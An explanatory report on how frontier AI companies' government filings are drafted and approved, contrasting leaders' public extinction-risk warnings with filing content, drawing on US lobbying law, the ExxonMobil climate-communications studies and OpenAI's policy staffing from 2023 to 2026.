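# Who writes AI companies' policy filings: government affairs teams and research leaders

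## Policy filings, the people who can shape them, and two explanations of the gap

A policy filing is a document in which a company states its position to a government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems write many of them, in the form of answers to government consultations, letters on bills and written testimony. Several of these companies' chief executives and scientists have publicly warned that AI could end in catastrophe, but the filings tend to focus on other subjects, such as infrastructure, competition with China and the burden of differing state laws.

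A statement-filing gap is a difference between what a company's leaders say publicly about AI risk or policy and what the company tells governments in its filings. It matters because officials may take a filing for the considered view of the people who understand the technology best. Policy staff may have written it without those people, or the leaders may have read every word. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because companies hardly ever publish who wrote or approved a filing.

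### How filings reach a government

The most orderly kind of filing is a response to a request for information (RFI), a government's public call for written views before it makes policy. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sought views on a national AI plan through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Anyone could respond by email or post until March 15. Each person or institution could submit one response of at most 15 pages, which had to name the person or organisation filing it. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, put the number of respondents at more than 8,000 in *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025).

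Under the one-response rule, a company must settle on a single text. A safety researcher who disagrees with that text may respond as a private individual but cannot file a second response on the company's behalf.

Letters on bills follow no such procedure. A company writes to a bill's sponsor, to a committee, or to the governor who will sign or veto the bill, and often decides for itself whether to publish the letter. Written testimony is the statement that a witness submits to a legislative committee for the record of a hearing. The witness usually answers questions about it too, so at least one identifiable person has to defend the text aloud, which an RFI response doesn't require.

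### Who drafts, who approves and who signs

Drafting a filing means writing the text, approving it means agreeing to its release, and signing it means putting a name to it. One person can do all three, but that is unlikely in a large company, so a signature alone doesn't show who wrote or approved the text. Staff may have given the signatory a finished letter, and the executive who gave final approval may not be named on it. An RFI response doesn't need to carry a personal name at all. The 2025 notice required respondents to declare that the document "is approved for public dissemination", a statement that doesn't identify who approved it.

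Job advertisements are the best public evidence of which team drafts a company's policy filings, and they point to government affairs, the staff who deal with governments. OpenAI and Google call this work "global affairs". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer is Chris Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House who later ran political fights for Airbnb and the crypto industry (Lapowsky, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*). In a June 2026 advertisement, *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs*, OpenAI gives global affairs the job of developing policy positions. The recruit would analyse bills, develop proposals and consult colleagues in legal, research and safety systems. The recruit would also make sure that the technical teams' "perspectives are reflected in our policy agenda and advocacy", though the advertisement doesn't give those teams a veto.

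Anthropic's job postings suggest a similar arrangement. In 2025 it advertised for a policy specialist to draft submissions for public comment, work on RFI responses and, with technical colleagues, turn the company's research into proposals. Another post was for someone to "build and maintain organizational consensus on technical policy positions", chiefly among experts in federal, state, national security and international affairs. Anthropic also sought a lawyer to help draft policy positions and replies to regulators. These postings describe intended duties, so they don't establish who wrote a given document.

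Executives above the policy staff can change or stop a filing. At OpenAI, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon oversees policy, legal, risk and social impact research, according to Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon*, a speaker biography. Another biography, also titled *Jason Kwon*, from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), adds marketing and communications. If the second biography is accurate, one executive has overseen both the filings and a good part of the public messaging, though he may not have read any particular filing. The chief executive can overrule everyone and sometimes signs filings or testifies in person.

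Research leadership means the chief scientist, the chief research officer and others who direct a company's technical work. When Mark Chen became OpenAI's chief research officer, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) said his job was to push the frontier "in capability and safety" and to tie research to products. Safety staff study or reduce the risks of the company's own models. They know most about what might go seriously wrong, and the advertisements describe them as people the policy team consults.

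### What US lobbying disclosure reveals

Federal law requires companies to disclose a good deal about their lobbyists but little about who writes their policy filings. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report every quarter. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, a report includes the client, the individual lobbyists, codes for the general issues, the chambers and agencies they lobbied, and income or spending. No entry identifies the author of a document. Outsiders can use the reports to track total spending. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, puts federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 at $2.22 million for OpenAI and $3.53 million for Anthropic.

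The reports also cover some of lobbyists' earlier government posts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) tells companies to list certain federal posts, including any job on a congressional staff, that a lobbyist held in the 20 years before first lobbying for that client. Campaign jobs and state government posts do not count. A job in the Clinton White House, which ended by January 2001, also does not count if the lobbyist first lobbied for an AI company after January 2021. GAO estimated that about 22 percent of reports may not properly disclose the posts they should list, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points.

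Most policy filings are not "lobbying contacts", the central category in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act*. The Act's definitions exclude testimony to a congressional committee, written comments in a public proceeding, and replies to a Federal Register notice that go to the official named in it. Work on these filings can still count as lobbying activity if it supports other contacts. A letter to a senator about a federal bill is a lobbying contact, but only state rules can cover a letter to a governor about a state bill.

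The definition of a lobbyist also excludes many drafters. It covers people who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for the client on lobbying activities over three months. In an example from the House guidance, a lawyer who spends 25 percent of his time on such activities but never contacts an official is not a lobbyist. Likewise, a policy writer who drafts all day and leaves the meetings to colleagues need not appear in any report.

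### The 2023 extinction statement beside a filing

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it as chief executives. Research leaders also signed, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction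 Statement Press Release* (2023), so the signatories' agreement is not in doubt. But here too signing was separate from drafting, since the executives signed a sentence that the Center had issued.

Company filings read quite differently. Brakel told his audience that many corporate responses to the 2025 RFI (OpenAI submitted one that March) warn of a fragmented regulatory environment. He takes the phrase as code for state AI laws, which the companies want Congress to preempt, or override with a federal law on the same subject. Some requests are narrower, such as a tax credit for training the engineers who ventilate and cool data centres, which Brakel attributes to OpenAI. A company may also ask for a safe harbor, which protects it from liability, or from a rule, if it meets stated conditions.

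The contrast is in emphasis. A person can believe in extinction risk and also want more ventilation engineers, and the 2023 signatories had not asked any government for a particular law. It would be an outright contradiction if, for example, a company's leader called for mandatory safety tests and the company wrote a letter opposing a bill that would require them.

### Divided authority and two-track messaging

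One explanation for the gap is divided authority, meaning that different people control filings and public statements and nobody reconciles them. For example, a chief scientist signs an open letter, a policy team with a deadline writes 15 pages on energy and exports, and neither reads the other's text. The other explanation is two-track messaging, meaning that leaders know of the gap and keep it because each audience gets the message that serves the company. Recruits and the public hear that the company takes the danger seriously, and officials hear why they should hold back from regulating. The two explanations lead to different expectations about what evidence will emerge.

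| Evidence | If authority is divided | If the company runs two tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise among staff | Research leaders and senior safety staff learn of the filing late and are taken aback | The leaders who make the public statements already know; any surprise is lower down |
| Correction once the gap is exposed | Somebody senior reconciles the texts, and later filings change | The company defends both texts, or gives way only where the gap has become costly |
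| Approval by the same executive | Separate people release the filing and the public statement | One executive knows of both and lets both stand |

Surprise at a filing is weak evidence unless it comes from someone whose job should have let them see the text early. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that OpenAI employees took concerns about some of the company's policy actions to its global affairs team in the spring of 2026. Their unease is compatible with either explanation, because rank-and-file researchers would be uninformed under both. Corrections are also ambiguous, since a company that had been running two tracks might well drop one after bad publicity. Its conduct on the next bill, when fewer people are watching, is more informative.

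Approval of both texts by one executive would be the strongest evidence of the three, but delegation makes it harder to interpret. A chief executive may hand policy to a trusted deputy, knowing roughly what the deputy will write and preferring not to read it. This is formally divided authority, but the motive is close to that of two-track messaging, so proof that two different people approved the texts would not rule out two-track messaging. Scholars who compared ExxonMobil's climate science with its public advertising had the same trouble inferring intent from documents written by different people.

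Comparing texts from different times can also make a gap appear where none existed, so a fair comparison uses texts from the same months. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, posted on September 9, 2026, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements tied to what AI systems can do. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The two positions look inconsistent, but the difference may reflect a change of mind or of political circumstances.

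The government's framing of its request can also explain why a company led with other topics, but not why it left out severe risk entirely. In the 2025 RFI, the government announced a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies burdensome requirements, which did little to encourage discussion of extinction. But it also welcomed comment on any relevant topic, and its examples included "risks, regulation and governance" along with technical and safety standards.

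### Accusations of inconsistency, and the case for sincerity

Suspicion of the leaders' motives dates from the day the extinction statement was published, when the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy in its headline. Brakel objects to the gap itself. He said that companies discuss ventilation engineers in Washington and "massive risks" on podcasts, and that researchers should be quicker to call out the "hypocrisy". But he also said that technical staff at these companies might not know what their government relations colleagues do from day to day, which is close to describing divided authority. He added that firms acting for their shareholders had little other choice. He offered no evidence about who had approved which text.

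In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the harsher charge of "duplicity". Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, he argues that AI executives talk up future catastrophe to distract from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and from laws that would address them. On this account, the public warnings are insincere. The evidence is circumstantial. Kayser-Bril points out that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 did not observe one, and that European leaders began talking about extinction shortly before they pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they made a secret agreement.

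*Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they regulate. Sacks, too, alleges calculation, but his complaint presupposes that Anthropic carries its public warnings into its lobbying, in which case there would be no gap between the two.

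Writers in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI extinction risk is common, have argued that the leaders' fears are sincere. They point out that most heads of the largest technology companies dismiss or play down the risk, which would be odd if alarm were an industry strategy. Meta's leaders, for example, did not sign the 2023 statement. They also cite earlier remarks and private conversations in which the founders of AI companies expressed the same fear. This argument somewhat weakens Kayser-Bril's explanation, which depends on the warnings being a tactic. It weakens Brakel's much less, because a frightened executive can still approve a filing that leaves the fear out, and the same writers accept that the industry has resisted regulation it publicly claims to want.

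## ExxonMobil: when scientists and public affairs staff wrote different documents

Outsiders who study an AI company's filings usually see only the finished texts. With ExxonMobil, the oil company formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, they could also compare internal papers with the company's scientific articles and public messages. In 2015 journalists published Exxon documents about its early climate research, and the company faced accusations that it had hidden what it knew. ExxonMobil called the reporting cherry-picked, put some of the same documents online with a list of its scientists' publications, and invited the public to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

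In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Harvard researchers Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents to see whether the company had given different audiences the same account of climate change. They concluded that it had not, and that it had misled the public.

### How the study compared the documents

The sample consisted of internal papers, peer-reviewed articles, other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like editorials. All the advertorials ran in The New York Times. They are the closest thing in the sample to policy filings, since companies buy them to influence public or official opinion.

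The two researchers marked passages in each document that accepted or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans, then gave the document one overall position. A paper that merely assumed that greenhouse gases cause warming counted as accepting it. One researcher coded every document. As a check, both independently coded a random 36 and agreed on the overall position for 89 percent of them.

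| Type of document | Documents | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed articles | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Newspaper advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

The percentages leave out documents that took no position. Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 percent) expressed doubt and two expressed both doubt and acceptance.

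The figure for internal papers depends heavily on Supran and Oreskes's decision not to count doubt that was reasonable at the time. They excused doubt that warming was happening in anything published up to 1990, and doubt that humans were causing it up to 1995. Those are the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, first reached each conclusion. Without this allowance, only three of 18 internal papers accepted human-caused warming outright, while 11 mixed acceptance with doubt and four expressed only doubt. A typical Exxon paper of the early 1980s predicted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but added that nobody could yet detect the warming. The internal papers therefore expressed more doubt than "80 percent" suggests, though 14 of the 18 still accepted the science at least in part.

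The internal papers and the advertorials are also hard to compare because they come largely from different periods. All but two of the internal papers predate the IPCC's 1990 report, whereas the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The peer-reviewed articles are a fairer comparison because they continued through the same years. In 2004, for example, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, published papers on storing carbon dioxide in the ocean that assumed the gas affects the climate. In an advertorial that year, the company told newspaper readers that scientific uncertainties still prevented objective judgments about the human role in recent climate change.

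Supran and Oreskes also looked for mentions of "stranded assets", meaning oil, gas and coal that climate policy might force companies to leave in the ground. They found the idea in 24 documents, seven of them internal, but in none of the advertorials. This result most resembles the gap at AI companies, because ExxonMobil left the risk to its reserves out of the advertorials rather than denying it.

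### The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate firms

ExxonMobil first attacked the researchers' selection of documents and their funding. Oreskes and Supran (2017) replied in a newspaper article, *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, that their sample had always included two advertorials at issue. They said that a Rockefeller charity had paid for two months of Supran's work, and conceded that they already had views about the company when they began.

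Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development, raised a more substantial objection in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), which appeared in the same journal as the study. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), he argued that the researchers had attributed Mobil's pre-merger advertorials to Exxon and then used them to show an inconsistency with Exxon's own research. InsideClimate News is a party to the dispute because it published the original Exxon documents.

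This defence relies on the documents having different authors. If Exxon employed the scientists and Mobil bought the advertorials, neither firm contradicted itself. The 2017 paper was open to this objection because it used "ExxonMobil" for all three companies in its text and totals, although its citations identified which firm had placed each advertorial.

Swarup also complained that the sample covered less than 3 percent of the available advertorials and that Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company, had collected them. Finally, he cited a critical review of the study's method by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes pointed out that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write the review for its defence against lawsuits, and that no peer-reviewed journal had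 published it. ExxonMobil's payment is a reason to read the review carefully, but it doesn't show that her criticisms were wrong.

### What the researchers found when they separated the firms

In an addendum to the study, also from October 2020, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives for more advertisements, bringing the total to 1,448. Most had nothing to do with climate. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 expressed doubt. That is 72 percent, lower than the 81 percent in the smaller sample but still a majority.

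They then examined the merged company alone. From 2000 to 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position (75 percent) expressed doubt. Swarup's objection does not apply to these, because Mobil no longer existed as a separate firm. If a document's type had no bearing on its position, a difference this large between the advertorials and the peer-reviewed articles would occur by chance less than once in ten million trials.

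The researchers also examined what Mobil knew before the merger. A 1983 Mobil status report described scientists' concern that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, and warned that fossil fuel use might be restricted if the public became alarmed. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer on climate science for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition. The primer concluded that contrarian theories offered no convincing case against the standard account of warming. Two years later Mobil told newspaper readers, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". Mobil was involved in both texts, so the discrepancy can't be defended here either on the grounds that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies.

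The researchers added that ExxonMobil inherited legal and moral responsibility for both predecessors. That makes the company answerable for the advertorials, but it doesn't show whether anyone in 1997 knew that one text contradicted another.

### Testing a defence based on different authorship

Two steps in this exchange can be applied to other companies. The first is to compare the public text with what the unit that wrote it had been told. If an AI company says that its policy team wrote a filing without its scientists, this means checking what the policy team knew about severe risk. The second is to check whether the gap remains after the separation ends. The merger put Exxon's scientists and Mobil's advertising programme under one management. If their separation had been the whole cause of the gap, the gap should have closed, but it persisted for at least five years.

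Even after the merger, scientists and public affairs staff could work in different offices, and comparing finished texts can't show who drafted or approved an advertorial. Other records cited in the 2017 study and its addendum help a little. In 1978 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the company's management committee a graph of projected warming. An internal record from 1982 lists a meeting on carbon dioxide between Exxon scientists and public affairs staff. These contacts make it hard to argue that the two groups never spoke, but they took place about twenty years before the merged company's advertorials.

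In a 2002 speech, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said the company did not believe science had established a link between fossil fuels and warming. The company's advertorials therefore expressed his stated view, and public affairs staff were not acting on their own. That September, Michael MacCracken, who had directed the office coordinating a US government assessment of climate change, wrote to Raymond about an advertorial attacking the assessment. He said that calling the company's position out of the mainstream was "a gross understatement". The company was still publishing doubts about climate science in 2004.

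Kheshgi, a scientist employed by ExxonMobil, co-wrote the summary for policymakers and several chapters of the IPCC's 2001 report. That same year, ExxonMobil gave reporters talking points asserting that the IPCC's members "are not scientists" and that scientists worked together only in the small teams that drafted its chapters.

None of this proves that Raymond privately believed Kheshgi. He may have sincerely thought his scientists were mistaken. In that case, the company gave readers a false picture of the science, but its chief executive said nothing he knew to be untrue. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse, because the company's research was public and an outside expert had written to its chief executive.

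The advertorials later changed, but only partly. From 2005, most advertorials that took a position accepted human-caused warming, but 14 of the 15 that accepted it did so only by implication, usually by discussing ways to cut emissions. Thirteen used the word "risk". *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, a follow-up study of 180 documents, found that such language played down the reality and seriousness of climate change. The company never acknowledged that its position had changed. Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, testified to a House subcommittee in 2010 that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, but he also said that no available climate model was "competent". The divided-authority explanation predicts correction after exposure, and these changes are weak evidence of it because the wording improved but nobody openly reconciled the texts.

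### Why one organisation can hold two positions

Research on organisations gives reasons to take both explanations seriously. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to compare several ways of explaining what a government does. The usual way treats the government as one person who chooses the action that best serves their goals. Another treats its actions as the outcome of bargaining among officials, each of whom has a job to protect and sees a different part of the problem. The result may be something that none of them would have chosen alone. Allison also stressed the role of routine. Soviet crews at first left their missile sites in Cuba uncamouflaged, which makes little sense if one person planned everything with secrecy in mind, but is easy to understand if the crews built the sites as they did at home.

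A policy filing could come about in the same way. Suppose a lawyer removes a sentence on catastrophic risk because a plaintiff might quote it, a product manager objects to a proposal for mandatory tests, and the energy team adds two pages on power lines. The finished text omits severe risk, though nobody set out to conceal it from the government. Readers who imagine the company as one person will think the omission was deliberate. But if the same office wins this bargaining every time, the leaders have presumably noticed and accepted the result.

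In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson, a Swedish scholar of organisations, argued instead that organisations depend on groups that want incompatible things, and can satisfy some of them with talk and others with decisions or action. He thought talk can even make the opposite action easier, because it pacifies people who would otherwise object. An AI company might keep worried researchers loyal through its executives' public warnings and investors content through its lobbying. This has the same effects as two-track messaging, but nobody has to plan it. Separate offices may each respond to their own audience, and the arrangement lasts because it keeps both groups satisfied.

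Brunsson's account makes the two explanations less distinct. A gap may begin as divided authority and become two-track messaging once a senior person sees that it is useful and leaves it alone. The important facts are then when the leaders learned of the gap and what they did next.

Lee Drutman, a political scientist, interviewed corporate lobbyists for *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) and found that they influence what executives want from government, as well as lobbying for it. Executives often know little about politics, so their in-house lobbyists explain which bills threaten the company, which ones offer an opportunity, and why it should care. The lobbyists also have a professional interest in finding work for themselves. A company's position on a bill may therefore start with its government affairs team, before its scientists or chief executive have formed a view.

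That supports divided authority as an explanation of where filings originate, but it fits less well with the idea that leaders are unaware of them. A lobbyist who has to persuade the chief executive that a bill is dangerous must tell them about the bill, and probably about the planned response. If AI companies work as Drutman describes, a filing may well surprise research leaders but will seldom surprise the chief executive.

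### What companies cite when they comment on AI rules

Citations give a modest clue to how much of a company's research enters its filings. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

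Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation, and only individuals cited fewer. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

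Tran and colleagues found no sign in business comments that companies were overwhelming officials with technical information, a tactic that critics of the industry have worried could give companies control of regulation. The researchers suggest that firms rely more on assertion, or on their own standing, than on outside evidence. They think this is hard to reconcile with companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy, which they describe as a possible delaying tactic. Trade associations cited more law and government material than businesses did, and the researchers suspect a division of labour in which associations make the legal case for their members.

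The pattern would fit policy staff writing the filings with little input from scientists. It would look the same if scientists had offered plenty of research and executives had decided not to use it. The business category also covers firms from every sector, and frontier AI developers are a small part of it. AI companies publish much of their safety research as technical reports and blog posts on their own sites, and the method may have counted some of these as websites. A filing that cites many of them could therefore appear to contain little research.

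### The missing drafts

The researchers who studied ExxonMobil had 32 internal papers, which journalists, an archive and the company itself had made public, often decades after Exxon staff wrote them. Even they compared finished documents and could not trace an advertorial from first draft to approval. For AI companies, the public has seen little of the drafts, safety staff's comments on them or the messages in which executives approved them, apart from what employees leak or the companies release.

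The two gaps also run in opposite directions. ExxonMobil's scientists described the danger in journals that few people read, while the company expressed doubt in newspapers with millions of readers. At AI companies, executives give the warnings in public, and the documents that say less about the danger go to governments. An official who reads an AI company's filing can easily look up what its chief executive has said about extinction, so the filing is less likely to deceive than an advertorial was. The company's leaders would also find it harder to claim they didn't know about the gap, since they gave the warnings themselves. Outsiders still can't tell whether those leaders read the filing, or whether someone cut the warning from an earlier draft.

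## OpenAI's policy staff, 2023 to 2026

Reporting on OpenAI's internal disputes shows who has run its policy work since 2023 and, less completely, whom they answered to. Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, was in charge in 2023. She had also held policy jobs at Facebook and at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). OpenAI hired her to lead its early outreach to officials in Washington and abroad. After ChatGPT's release, much of that work was explaining the technology to policymakers and winning them over.

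### The 2023 licensing proposal

In May 2023 Makanju sat behind Sam Altman at a Senate hearing where Altman proposed that the government license companies developing large language models, the kind of AI that runs ChatGPT. A company would need a license to build its most capable systems, and the government could revoke it. Lawmakers called Altman's attitude "refreshing", Lapowsky writes, though he has since retreated from the licensing proposal.

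Altman signed the extinction statement later the same month, so his request to the Senate matched his public statements. A veteran of one administration was already running policy at OpenAI when he asked for a strict rule, so later gaps between the two are hard to blame on the company's habit of hiring people from politics alone.

OpenAI did not consistently favour strict rules before its policy leadership changed, either. In 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act, TIME reported in June 2023.

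A former Biden official called Makanju "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety", but he never worked directly with her successor and so couldn't compare the two. A former Obama official said she was trying to get OpenAI heard and seen as "a constructive player". That remark suggests a commercial reason for the company's openness to regulation. In 2023 OpenAI needed access to policymakers, and no American state had come close to passing a law on frontier models.

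### Chris Lehane's arrival and career

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Chris Lehane, then a consultant, advised him during the dispute. Lehane joined the company in early 2024 as vice president of public works, and that August he replaced Makanju as head of policy, as vice president of global policy. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI had moved Makanju against her will to a less prominent job. The company declined to discuss personnel. By October Makanju was vice president of global impact.

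Lehane later became chief global affairs officer. He probably reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who oversees policy, according to his Stanford biography. But Lehane had helped Altman, the chief executive, through the worst week of Altman's career, so he can probably reach him directly whatever the formal reporting line.

Lehane trained as a lawyer and became a spokesman in the Clinton White House. He was on a team that responded to the growing number of investigations into the administration, and Newsweek called him and his colleague Mark Fabiani the "Masters of Disaster". He has also worked for Democratic candidates. According to a biography in *Topplobbyist försöker påverka inför valet 2028*, from the Swedish news site Omni, he was Airbnb's head of global policy and public affairs from 2015 to 2022, when he moved to Haun Ventures, a firm that invests in cryptocurrency.

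At Airbnb, he helped the company resist local housing rules. He also set up Fairshake, a super PAC for the crypto industry. A super PAC is a political fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In the 2024 elections, Fairshake worked to defeat politicians critical of crypto.

Lehane has described his methods openly. A book on damage control that he co-wrote in 2012 includes the commandment "Respond with Overwhelming Force". In a talk at Amherst College, he said that a company's opponents should not be able to attack it without "having to pay some type of price", and that at the least the public should learn who they are and what they stand to gain.

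Someone with Lehane's career knows how to find out what voters and legislators care about, and how to make opposition politically risky. He has to rely on technical colleagues to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because his career did not prepare him to do so.

In a memo he wrote in November 2026, OpenAI's policy chief predicts that AI will be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election and sets out five questions for candidates (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*). The questions deal with competition with China, affordability, taxation, jobs, children, and how to keep AI safe and under human control. He compares backing a moratorium on data centres to voting for the Iraq war in 2002. In polling he cites, 66 percent of voters supported continued AI development, including 53 percent who wanted stronger safeguards, while 24 percent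 favoured a pause.

He addressed the memo to candidates for office, so it isn't a policy filing. It includes safety as one of several election issues.

### What former staff, friends and OpenAI say about him

Some OpenAI employees learned about Lehane's past only in October 2024, when The New Yorker published a long account of his work for the crypto industry. One former employee told Lapowsky that colleagues who read it were shocked, and remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?" The former employee described the earlier staff as high-minded intellectuals who took the company's mission seriously, and said Lehane's growing influence had contributed to some safety-focused colleagues' decisions to leave.

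Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, but much of the criticism from inside OpenAI comes from this one anonymous former employee. She discloses that the publisher of Transformer, where her article appeared, has received money from the Future of Life Institute, Mark Brakel's employer. The funding doesn't discredit the former employee's account, but other former staff would need to confirm how widely colleagues shared the reaction.

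Lehane's defenders have interests of their own. Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, called him a "guerilla warrior" and credited him with saving the crypto industry in the United States. Lehane sits on Coinbase's board, and the company was a large donor to Fairshake. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that Lehane "truly cares about kids and families". Steyer has known him for years and had recently joined OpenAI in backing a child-safety ballot measure. A friend and former colleague said that Lehane fights ruthlessly, but only after deciding that the cause fits his values.

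OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that Lehane's aim was "making sure AI's disruption works to people's benefit" and that the company relies on "technical input" when it forms policy positions. This only partly answers the charge that policy staff ignore the researchers, because a department can ask for advice and then decide against it.

### Who else OpenAI hired

By March 2026 Ann O'Leary had joined OpenAI as vice president of global policy. She had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signs or vetoes the state's AI bills and is a friend of Lehane's.

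Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that the global affairs team added three people in September to work on state policy. They joined to help with a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which several large states pass similar laws and so create a national standard without Congress. OpenAI had recruited Sanghyun Lee from Google in April to lead policy for Asia and the Pacific. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*, he was already leaving by the autumn, for reasons that remain unclear.

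| Person | Post at OpenAI | Earlier work | Worked for a politician or administration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Makanju | Head of policy until August 2024 | Obama administration, Facebook, Starlink | Yes |
| Chris Lehane | Head of policy from August 2024 | Clinton White House, Democratic candidates, Airbnb, crypto | Yes |
| Ronnie Chatterji | Chief economist from 2024 | Obama and Biden White Houses, Commerce Department | Yes |
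| Ann O'Leary | Vice president of global policy, by March 2026 | Governor Newsom's office | Yes |
| Sanghyun Lee | Head of Asia-Pacific policy from April 2026 | Google | None reported |
| Jessica Schumer | Northeastern states, from September 2026 | Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, Amazon | Yes |
| Caulder Harvill-Childs | Southeastern states, from September 2026 | Office of Georgia's Republican House speaker, Meta | Yes |
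| Thomas MacLellan | State cyber defence, from September 2026 | Cybersecurity companies, National Governors Association | None reported |

Six of these eight had worked for a politician or an administration, most of them Democratic, and none of the eight came from AI research. Their experience varies a good deal. Lehane made his name in political fights, Chatterji is an economist who advised two presidents, and Schumer most recently ran Amazon's public policy work in New York. Six in eight probably overstates the share of the whole team with political experience, because journalists are more likely to report the hiring of a Senate leader's daughter than that of a junior analyst.

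Lehane also led OpenAI's communications team in 2026 while the company looked for a successor to Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, who left in January. OpenAI offered the job to Jill Hazelbaker of Uber in the spring, but she turned it down, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). She accepted in November and is due to start in December as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes her as a veteran of tech and political communications.

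So for most of the year, the same executive supervised both the government affairs and press teams. If a filing from those months differed from an official OpenAI announcement, it would be hard to blame poor coordination between the two teams. Poor coordination could still explain why a filing differed from what Altman or a research leader said on a podcast, since a communications chief can't control every remark they make.

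### Miles Brundage and the limits on publishing

OpenAI also employed people to study policy rather than advocate it. Miles Brundage spent more than six years there and eventually led AGI Readiness, which considered how the company and society should prepare for AGI. He announced his departure in October 2024 and wrote in a farewell post that the tightening limits on what he could say in published research "have become too much".

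Brundage's responsibilities had been shrinking for some time. He had once worked on methods for testing AI safety and on current questions of national and international governance. According to Meyer, some of his research on near-term policy had passed to Makanju and Lehane, leaving him with the distant problem of superhuman AI. When he left, OpenAI dissolved his team and assigned its economists to Chatterji. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have finally led Brundage to leave, but this is a guess, and Brundage didn't respond to Meyer's questions.

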